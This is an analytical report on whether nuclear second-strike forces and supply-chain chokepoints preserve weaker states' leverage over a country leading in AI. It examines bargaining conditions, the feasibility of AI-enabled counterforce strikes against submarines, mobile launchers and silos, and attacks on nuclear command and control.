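# Whether nuclear deterrence and supply-chain chokepoints preserve laggards' leverage against an AI-leading power

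## What gives a country behind in AI any leverage over the leader?

Artificial intelligence may make one country far richer and better armed than all the others. While it pulls ahead, that country will probably want chips, minerals or datacenter sites from the others, or want them not to attack it. In return, it can promise them a share of the gains from AI or a guarantee of their security. But by the time it has to keep that promise, it may not need them at all.

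Here, the AI leader is the state whose AI systems, and the industry and armed forces built with them, are clearly ahead of every rival's. A laggard is any state behind the leader, rich or poor, nuclear-armed or not. Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision by threatening to harm it or withholding something it needs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Because neither country yet knows which will get there first, both have reason to agree in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A sure 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth matters more than the last. If value rises with the square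 root of the share, for instance, the sure fifth is worth about 45% as much as the whole, and the gamble only 20%. But this reasoning works only while the outcome is unknown. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once one country has superintelligence, it has no incentive left to share.

### When a self-interested leader keeps its word

Suppose the leader cares only about its own interests. It will keep the promise as long as

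*p × C > G*

where *G* is what the leader gains by breaking the promise, *C* is the cost the laggard can impose in response, and *p* is the chance that the laggard really would impose it. All three are the leader's own estimates, so a laggard with a working threat that the leader doesn't believe in has no leverage. Strictly, *p* counts only the extra chance of punishment that comes from breaking the promise. If the laggard seems likely to attack whatever the leader does, good behaviour buys the leader nothing.

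Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would save $2 trillion by not paying out the promised share. The laggard can do $20 trillion of damage in response, and the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it would. The expected cost of cheating is $4 trillion, twice the gain, so the leader pays. If the leader then builds defences or finds another supplier, so that the laggard can do only $5 trillion of damage, the expected cost falls to $1 trillion and the leader does better by breaking its promise. The laggard is as determined as before and may not know that anything has changed. With these figures, the leader breaks even on cheating when the laggard can do $10 trillion of damage.

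The leader may also break its promise even if the laggard's threat remains intact. When a laggard insists on a fixed percentage of the leader's AI income, the leader saves more by cheating the faster that income grows. If the share is worth $5 trillion a few years later, an expected penalty of $4 trillion is no longer enough to deter the leader from withholding it.

Very different threats can satisfy the same condition. Nuclear retaliation would cost the leader an enormous amount, but the laggard might well die carrying it out, so the leader may think it improbable. An embargo on chip equipment costs far less and is much easier to believe. A 2% chance of losing $200 trillion and a 50% chance of losing $8 trillion both come to $4 trillion. (Real governments probably don't multiply this coolly, and most would pay extra to avoid even a small risk of annihilation.)

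*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which gives each side information about the other, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs for whoever defects. A laggard needs both, because even perfect inspections would only let it detect the leader's cheating quickly, not respond to it.

The leader could also bind itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan under which less powerful countries would press the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. Forethought acknowledges that this asks a lot, since the US would have to be unable to attack even by retraining the AI, switching it off or training a stronger one, which amounts to a permanent handover of power to a machine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure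 rivals who fear that it could "easily trample them", warns that the ability to make binding commitments might help adversaries coerce the US into making more of them. So a laggard would need other leverage at least until such a commitment was in place, and probably to obtain it.

### Threats, and who can make them

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop an adversary from doing something, while compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined, is the use of a threat to make an adversary do something, such as hand over part of its income. A security guarantee against invasion relies on deterrence. Getting a share of AI's gains relies more on compellence, because the leader has to keep paying year after year.

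Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike would be suicidal as long as the victim can still inflict unacceptable damage in return. To preserve that ability, states put missiles on submarines, in hardened silos and on trucks. A small arsenal that the enemy could not find would deter more than a very large one it could destroy on the ground, because deterrence depends on how much would survive.

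A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, takes the idea from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that states with jurisdiction over the central nodes of global networks can cut adversaries off from them. A high market share is not enough, since a buyer with two years of stock can withstand a one-year embargo. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four other factors that matter: inventories, the cost of switching, and the time it takes to qualify a new supplier and to build new capacity.

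Laggards differ a great deal in which of these threats they can make.

| Kind of laggard | Examples | What it can threaten or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear powers | Russia, China | Retaliation against many cities |
| Small nuclear powers | Britain, France, North Korea, Pakistan | A few devastating hits |
| Suppliers | Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Lithography machines, advanced chips, materials, memory |
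| Datacenter hosts | The Gulf states | Land, power and physical access to the leader's computers |
| States with none of these | Most of the world | Markets, votes, diplomatic support |

Some countries fit more than one category. China has nuclear weapons and also refines minerals that chipmakers need. Japan and South Korea supply the United States but also rely on its nuclear protection, so if the US is the AI leader, withholding supplies would mean threatening the country that protects them. Suppliers also depend on others. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), American design and cloud companies need Asian factories, memory and assembly, while the factories need foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers need specialised parts from abroad. A supplier that stops shipping to the leader should therefore expect the leader to withhold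 something in return.

In June 2026, states in the last row and many allies saw that the leader also has leverage over them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Although the case did not involve a promise to share gains, it showed that a government could withdraw access to frontier AI by administrative order. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply optics, wafers, memory and production equipment that American companies depend on, but it advises all three against using this dependence to apply pressure because doing so would invite a confrontation.

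### How large the lead is in December 2026

The United States leads in publicly available models, and Chinese companies are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a public proprietary model first matched the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on an index combining many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

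A three-month gap is short by past standards. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said estimates of six to 12 months were now out of date.

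The headline was overstated, at least for the skills that matter most in a conflict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests from that month, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test using 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government preparing to break a promise would use an unreleased model.

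Measuring the lag in months also understates the gap if progress speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that tenfold pace, a country 93 days behind would be missing about two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If AI went from roughly human-level to far superhuman within weeks or months, known as a fast takeoff, the country could miss the whole transition.

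Leverage depends on the leader's advantage in industry and weapons, which is different from a lead in models. The cost *C* falls when the leader has built sensors that find submarines, interceptors, or factories that replace a foreign supplier, not when an American model scores higher on an index. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' view that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production, which would slow the effect.

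The United States already fits the full definition of an AI leader relative to Britain or Pakistan, but its lead over China is in models and computing investment. American private investment in AI came to nearly $286 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to figures Brookings cites, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state money. But China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about two million in use, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) also puts it ahead in energy infrastructure. It is unclear which of the two would win a race to turn superintelligence into factories, as Forethought also says. This uncertainty is one reason smaller countries have leverage, since both the United States and China might want their help.

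### Whether the leverage lasts

On one view, nuclear weapons and scarce inputs will continue to constrain even a leader with superhuman AI. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that resolve matters more than relative power between nuclear states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on issues over which Russia would risk nuclear escalation. To escape that limit, an AI leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications used to order a launch, or intercept the retaliatory strike. It would also need great confidence that the attempt would work, since a single surviving submarine could ruin it. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues summarise, thinks that countermeasures could thwart such attempts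 and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The argument about scarce inputs is that the leader's AI runs on chips, and the leader will need other countries' machines to make more chips as long as it cannot build its own machines.

The opposing view is that nuclear deterrence and supply-chain chokepoints only delay the laggards' loss of leverage. Forethought expects that superintelligence would by default make the US economically dominant, perhaps with 99% of world output, and that other countries will have less leverage the longer they wait to make demands. Chokepoints weaken because every threat to use one gives the buyer a reason to stockpile and build substitutes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how the nuclear deterrent might be lost even under an agreement that everyone obeyed. A laggard lets the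 leader proceed on condition that the leader builds no technology that would threaten the laggard's arsenal today. By the time somebody thinks of a threatening technology that the agreement did not foresee, the laggard is too far behind, economically and technologically, to do much about it.

Each camp accepts part of the other's argument. Lalwani grants that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", because the first view assumes laggards will have time to respond to each new threat. Forethought allows that middle powers might keep considerable economic and military weight indefinitely if they retain access to frontier AI, and wants those with a second-strike capability to keep it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a laggard can hide, harden and rebuild faster than the leader can deploy what its AI invents.

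The rest of it concerns what the leader has promised. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether AI will undo nuclear deterrence, but argue that even intact deterrence has limits. A United States that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A leader's failure to make a promised payment looks more like that expansion than like an invasion. In terms of the condition above, *C* would be as large as ever and *p* close to zero, so a laggard's arsenal might protect its borders for decades without ever securing it a share of what the leader promised.

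## Could an AI leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they are used?

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call it a splendid first strike if it is so complete that no retaliation follows. To carry one out, an AI leader would have to destroy submarines at sea, missile-carrying trucks on land and missiles in underground silos, all within minutes of each other. (Bombers are easier, since in peacetime they mostly sit at known airfields.)

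In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons had made nuclear weapons easier to destroy even when hardened against blast, and that a "revolution in remote sensing" had made hidden ones easier to find. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, extends the argument to AI in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale contends that a country far enough ahead in AI could build the satellites, drones and missiles for a disarming strike faster than its rival could adapt.

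### How good the attack would have to be

Imagine a rival with six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers (the missile-carrying trucks) out on the roads. The attacker destroys each submarine with probability 0.95 and each launcher with probability 0.99. The chance of destroying all of them is

*0.95⁶ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.735 × 0.366 ≈ 0.27*

An attack that is very likely to destroy each target therefore still leaves at least one intact almost three times in four. Usually the survivors will include a launcher, which carries one missile. But in about a quarter of attempts at least one submarine escapes, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 106 targets, the attacker could miss each one with a probability of only about 0.0001, or roughly one in 10,000.

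This calculation assumes that outcomes are independent, so missing one launcher makes the attacker no more likely to miss the next. Real failures would probably cluster. Suppose the attacker's method of tracking launchers has a 99% chance of working on all 100 and otherwise works on none, while its method of tracking submarines has a 95% chance of working on all six and otherwise works on none. The chance of total success is then 94%, although each target is as likely to be destroyed as before. But a failed attack would leave the rival with all 100 launchers, all six submarines, or both.

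One breakthrough, such as a sensor that could detect submarines at any depth, would improve the attacker's odds against every submarine at once, and one successful deception would lower them just as broadly. If there is a 10% chance that the rival has found a way to fool the attacker's image-recognition software, the chance of total success is at most 90%, however good the missiles are.

The number of targets also matters. Britain has no land-based nuclear missiles and usually keeps one missile submarine at sea. If an attacker had the same 0.95 chance of destroying that submarine and was certain to destroy the others in port, it would have a 95% chance of destroying the whole force.

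### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening for them. Modern missile submarines are hardly louder than the sea around them. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, examined whether new technology will expose these submarines and concluded that they are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

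An attack submarine can be sure of finding a stationary target by sweeping the whole area once in strips, but a moving target may slip into water that has already been searched. Finding a moving target with 95% probability takes about three times as long as one full pass, and 99% takes more than four times as long. (The chance of success by time *t* is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the time for one pass.) By the same formula, a 99% chance of having found all six submarines in the example would take more than six passes, and the ones found first would have moved by then unless something had followed them.

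A more sensitive detector finds submarines sooner but also reports more things that aren't submarines. Suppose the leader divides ten million square kilometres of ocean into one-kilometre squares and checks each square every hour. Even with only one false alarm per million checks, it would get 240 false alarms a day and have to work out which reports trace the path of a real submarine. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can lose its targets above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. A smarter AI could extract more from the data, but it could not recover a signal that the sensors never picked up. The density at which tracking fails varies between systems, so the leader might overcome the problem by building better sensors or many more of them.

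The United States has tracked a rival's hidden nuclear weapons before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it was better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than people commonly acknowledge, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy summarised for 80,000 Hours. Soviet submarines were noisy, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US had laid microphones on the seabed. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* recounts that once longer-range missiles let the submarines stay near home, American ships towed listening arrays and the US tapped several undersea communication lines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

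Even then, Winter-Levy says, the US could not have pulled off a splendid first strike. But the episode is good evidence that a technological lead can expose much of a nuclear power's fleet while that power is slow to respond. The US has since lost much of its advantage. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 in total by late 2022. An American general has described one of Russia's newest submarines as nearly as quiet as US ones. A retired Navy intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the US could not be highly certain of finding even China's noisier missile submarines in a crisis.

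An AI leader would probably try to combine many weak clues. Stefanick and Pimpale discuss most of the same technologies but reach different conclusions.

| Technology | What it picks up | Main limits | What the hider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar with AI processing | Sound from machinery and propellers | Background noise, which varies with place and season | Move slowly, play recordings of submarines elsewhere |
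| Radar satellites | Faint wakes on the surface | Wakes weaken when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong | Slow down, dive, jam the radar |
| Lidar satellites, which use laser pulses | Light reflected from the hull | Cloud, sea ice and a depth of about 200 metres | Dive deeper, shine false signals at the satellite |
| Magnetic detectors | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field by the hull | A range of about one kilometre for ordinary instruments | Tow or anchor magnetic decoys |
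| Underwater drones | A submarine that something else has already found | Endurance, speed and communications | Lead the drone past friendly sensors |

Several of these limits are severe. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so extending a detector's range from one kilometre to six requires 216 times the sensitivity. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers can already reach six kilometres, but that is tiny compared with an ocean. The range of passive sonar depends heavily on how the submarine behaves. In the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide near Okinawa, Chinese naval researchers estimated that an American array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at one to six kilometres and a fast one at up to 49.

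Pimpale points out that an attacker could wait until the skies are clear enough for lidar. But they would have to be clear over every submarine at once, and Stefanick reports cloud cover of 50% to nearly 80% over the Taiwan Strait. If each of six submarines had an independent 50% chance of a clear sky, all six would be exposed on one day in 64. With a 20% chance, it would be one day in about 43 years. Submarines patrolling the same sea share its weather, which makes clear skies over all of them more likely than these figures suggest, but those below 200 metres would stay hidden even under clear skies.

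The most recent technical study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (2026), is also sceptical. It found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection of nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), and only gradually. Sanchez's earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains the method, which uses rough calculations to check whether each sensor's physical performance could come close to what the task needs. Quantum sensors don't address the obstacles that currently limit detection, while satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. The AI part of this assessment relies on unclassified results, so it can't exclude a secret advance.

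Hiders can use much of the same technology. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, areas of sea near home that their ships, aircraft and seabed sensors protect. An American attack submarine that enters a bastion to search for them can itself be detected. Stefanick's rule is that, if both sides search randomly, the chance that the defender detects the intruder first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. A defender whose sensors detect intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find its submarines will therefore detect the intruder first 75% of the time. If an intruder starts trailing a missile submarine, the submarine can lead it over friendly sensors, a manoeuvre that Cold War analysts called delousing. Russia has also advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres.

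American submarines instead disperse over tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. If China led in AI, it would have to search globally to find them. If the US led, it would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines but would have to search defended water.

Stefanick's forecast rests partly on the physics of search and partly on the assumption that American, Chinese and Russian technology will improve in parallel, which would not hold if one country had a large AI lead. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about ordinary progress, but argues that a leader could get many years ahead of its rival in technology. Lieber and Press had also thought that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would favour the side searching for submarines. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically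 valid basis for this claim as applied to American submarines. Pimpale gives more engineering detail, but does not show that all the sensors would work together against a submarine trying to hide.

### Road-mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. These can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage netting, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Even if an attacker finds one, it can drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight.

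Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres and the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour. If a satellite last saw it 10 minutes before impact, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, and covering that circle takes at least 11 warheads. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the US and Russia or China, covering the circle takes at least 100. Roads restrict where a launcher can go, so the real numbers would be lower, but doubling either the delay or the launcher's speed would still quadruple the search area.

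AI could shrink that area. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect more data than human analysts can process, and machine learning is well suited to picking trucks out of images. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, and commercial ones can already image moving objects the size of a truck. They currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale, but a large enough constellation could cover it continuously. The US plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that technology was making the US and others better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

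Specialists who have modelled the problem are more doubtful. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) concluded that China's DF-31 launchers might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the US arsenal, but doubted that a proposed American space radar could track them continuously if China took fairly simple precautions. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) qualitatively modelled how several kinds of sensor might work together, and argues that earlier scholars tacitly assumed launcher crews would operate badly. On this analysis, crews that adapt their movements to the satellites can easily keep their missiles survivable today, and technical countermeasures could extend that survivability into the near future.

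Some of the countermeasures are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque fabric over the mesh blocks cameras. Decoy trucks add false targets, jammers flood the radar with noise, and steep valleys can hide launchers from it. Radar satellites also have to trade one capability for another. According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), one mode detects only moving targets and another has a limited field of view. A launcher can avoid detection in the first mode by parking. Pimpale thinks a government could put all the simple countermeasures in place within a few months.

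The attacker could then try to get around them, for example with a lidar satellite tuned to detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh, although detecting a single truck from orbit would require much better lasers and sensors than today's. The hider could seal and ventilate the tunnels or power its launchers from an electric rail. Pimpale observes that this would turn a cheap force able to use any road into an expensive network of fixed shelters, like those the US considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. Many launchers might still survive, but the attacker would at least know which tunnels to bomb.

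All this assumes that the launchers have left their bases. Russia and China normally keep them in garrisons at known locations and send them out in a crisis. Launchers in garrison would be among the easiest targets in a surprise attack. A laggard worried about its rival's AI could keep more of them on the road, but this would wear out vehicles, tire crews and increase the risk of accidents.

### Silos

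A missile silo doesn't move, and satellites can photograph it being built. Concrete and steel protect it, and its owner can launch the missile before an attack arrives.

Accuracy has weakened the first of these. Engineers measure it by circular error probable, or CEP, the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance *R*, a standard formula gives its chance of doing so as

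*P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)*

When *R* equals the CEP, a missile has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance halves the CEP, the chance rises to 94%, and if it cuts the CEP to a third, to 99.8%. At that point, the missile is more likely to malfunction than to miss. If one missile in ten malfunctions, an attacker who needs a 99.99% chance of destroying each silo must aim four missiles at it, assuming that they fail independently.

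Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, notes that several countries already have short- and medium-range missiles that land within 50 metres of their target half the time (a CEP of 50 metres), but that no country has an intercontinental missile that accurate. At that accuracy, a five-kiloton warhead, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would be enough to destroy a hardened silo. With a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. AI could plausibly help make missiles more accurate, because much of the remaining work is in signal processing and guidance software.

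Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people through blast and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate, very small warheads could keep deaths from a whole counterforce strike to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one. That estimate looks optimistic if the attacker also has to use large weapons against submarines and dispersed launchers, or hit bomber bases near cities.

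Governments have misjudged how well an attack on missile silos would work before. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and simplified calculations indicated that it would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" became the main justification for the MX and Trident II missiles. Bunn and Tsipis objected that such calculations left out the large uncertainties in any real attack, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the window never existed. American planners also produced a secret study in 1983, which found that, on generous assumptions, the MX might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

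The second protection, firing before the warheads land, depends on warning and quick decisions. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. Leaders may need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, even if their communications work. Silos therefore depend more on the defender's speed, and less on staying hidden, than the other two kinds of weapon do.

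### Whether a large AI lead would be enough

Pimpale believes these defences have held because overcoming all of them would cost too much, not because it is physically impossible. If AI did most of the design, systems integration and compliance work, the leader could afford large satellite constellations and fleets of drones. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing.

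The savings would have to go well beyond office work, though. Pimpale expects military hardware to become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to illustrate where the savings could come from. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Eliminating both would make the product two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of these costs would fall, since suppliers could also automate their engineering. But Pimpale concedes that mass production depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and calls this the biggest uncertainty in detecting submarines.

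The AI may arrive earlier than Pimpale's scenario assumes. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI will be able to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. Today's models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The hardware would take longer to build. Pimpale estimates at least a year or two for satellites, and two to four years for a surveillance system able to expose submarines.

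Whether a laggard could respond in time depends on the weapon. It could cover the roads its launchers use with netting in months. A new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so its existing submarines could be vulnerable for several years unless decoys, jamming and new patrol patterns protected them in the meantime. Submarines are the hardest of its weapons to find today, but a laggard that relies on them alone would be the most vulnerable to a breakthrough in detecting them.

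Surprise would help the attacker more than any single sensor. In peacetime the launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Suppose only two of the six submarines are at sea, and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each and is certain to destroy everything else. Its chance of total success then rises from 27% to 90%, though assuming certainty is generous to the attacker. Pimpale also thinks that preparing such an attack would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces. If the plan leaked, the rival would send its submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, and the attacker would have to search for all of them again.

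Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that the hider needs comparable AI, because many useful countermeasures are low-tech and the hider only has to create enough uncertainty to deter an attack. They also cite Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that AI could help a state design better deceptions, which would offset improvements in surveillance. Geist also suggests that parts of the search problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely advanced AI could not solve them in any useful time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this might be going too far. Even if Geist is right, intractability would be a weak guarantee for a laggard, because an attacker only needs a solution that works on the forces its rival actually has.

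The two sides differ most over speed. Pimpale thinks the leader's AI could develop answers to each countermeasure faster than the laggard could introduce new ones. Winter-Levy agrees that the laggard could be dangerously vulnerable for a time, but expects military organisations to absorb new technology slowly even if it appears suddenly. A laggard may also fail to notice that it has become vulnerable. It can see a new satellite constellation or thousands of sensors in the ocean, but not a sudden, large improvement in the leader's software for interpreting pictures and recordings that the leader was already collecting.

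### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A leader could test many parts of the plan by firing missiles at dummy silos, hunting its own submarines and checking whether its software can keep track of trucks on its own roads. But it could not practise destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, and a trial run against the real targets might look like the start of a war.

The missing tests matter because the required success rate is so high. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. No navy will get that many attempts at a Chinese or Russian missile submarine. The attacker also can't learn much from its apparent success at tracking, because its records would look complete even if it were following only 100 of a rival's 104 launchers.

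Superhuman AI could replace some of the tests with simulations. These would be most useful for physical questions, such as how sound travels through a particular sea or how a silo door responds to blast. They would help less with anything the rival has deliberately concealed, such as a new decoy, an unknown garrison or a change in a submarine captain's orders. The failures that would ruin the attack are those that many targets share, and if a simulation rests on a false assumption, adding more missiles to it won't reveal the mistake.

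Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI reported, with 100% certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on its advice. The US did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to fear of public opinion and reluctance to start another war. That precedent offers a laggard some reassurance, but a president whose AI had been right about everything else for several years might trust it more readily. The leading power would also need less confidence to strike if it had good missile defences or was willing to lose a city.

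Pimpale suggests that if the leader openly showed it could disarm a laggard, the laggard might give in without a fight. The leader would then avoid launching an untested attack. But to be convincing, it would have to reveal something about how it finds the weapons, perhaps by telling the laggard where its submarines had been that week. The laggard would then know that its hiding places had failed and could start changing them the same day.

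## Could it stop retaliation by attacking command and communications?

Even if an AI leader cannot find all of a rival's nuclear weapons, it might stop the rival from ordering them to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts and links that a state uses to detect an attack and order launches. Most public information describes the American system, but the AI leader might be targeting Russia's, China's or North Korea's, and some of these are probably easier to break into.

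### From warning to launch order

Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, divides nuclear command and control into four jobs. The system must detect and identify an attack, convene the president and senior advisers, send the president's authenticated decision to the forces, and keep control of the forces that survive.

Warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that the United States compares sensors that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, before telling the president that an attack is under way. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and their faults were unrelated, both would give one on the same day about once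 in 2,700 years.

The main command posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command in Omaha, Nebraska. The US also has flying command posts in converted airliners in case an attack destroys those on the ground. One type, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles itself. Orders travel by landline, undersea cable, radio and hardened satellite. Estimates of the number of separate systems range from more than 150 to about 250.

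Several of these parts are hard to destroy. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and that the Earth's curvature limits how far away radar can track a flying command post.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the governing rule as "always/never", which means the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise. These two requirements conflict because most ways of making retaliation harder to block also make it easier to start by mistake.

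### Blinding, delay and doubt

A cyber or electronic attack on NC3 could blind the warning sensors, delay the orders, or make leaders doubt that the system works.

Blinding an enemy's warning sensors matters most if that enemy relies on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Checking one kind of sensor against another protects against false alarms but makes blinding easier, because an attacker may need to disable only one kind to leave leaders unsure. But the victim would learn of the attack from the first explosions and could still fire any weapons that survived them.

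Delay is probably more useful to the attacker, because it gives the rest of the attack time to arrive. Suppose satellites report a launch two minutes after liftoff, leaders need 15 minutes to assess it and send an order, and the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. The defender then has 13 minutes to spare, so an attacker who can add 15 minutes of confusion can destroy the defender's missiles in their silos. Delay also makes mobile launchers more vulnerable. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher ordered out of its garrison 20 minutes late will be up to 20 kilometres closer to it when the warheads land. Delay matters much less for submarines already at sea, since an hour is rarely enough to find one that the attacker wasn't already following.

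Winter-Levy also thinks cyberattacks would mainly buy time for strikes on the weapons themselves. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay explain that hacking alone would achieve little because the victim would eventually restore its communications, expect an attack, and prepare to launch. They cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme that East German intelligence learned about from stolen documents. Its reported methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack, striking command bunkers, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. These methods make sense only as preparation for a strike on the Soviet arsenal.

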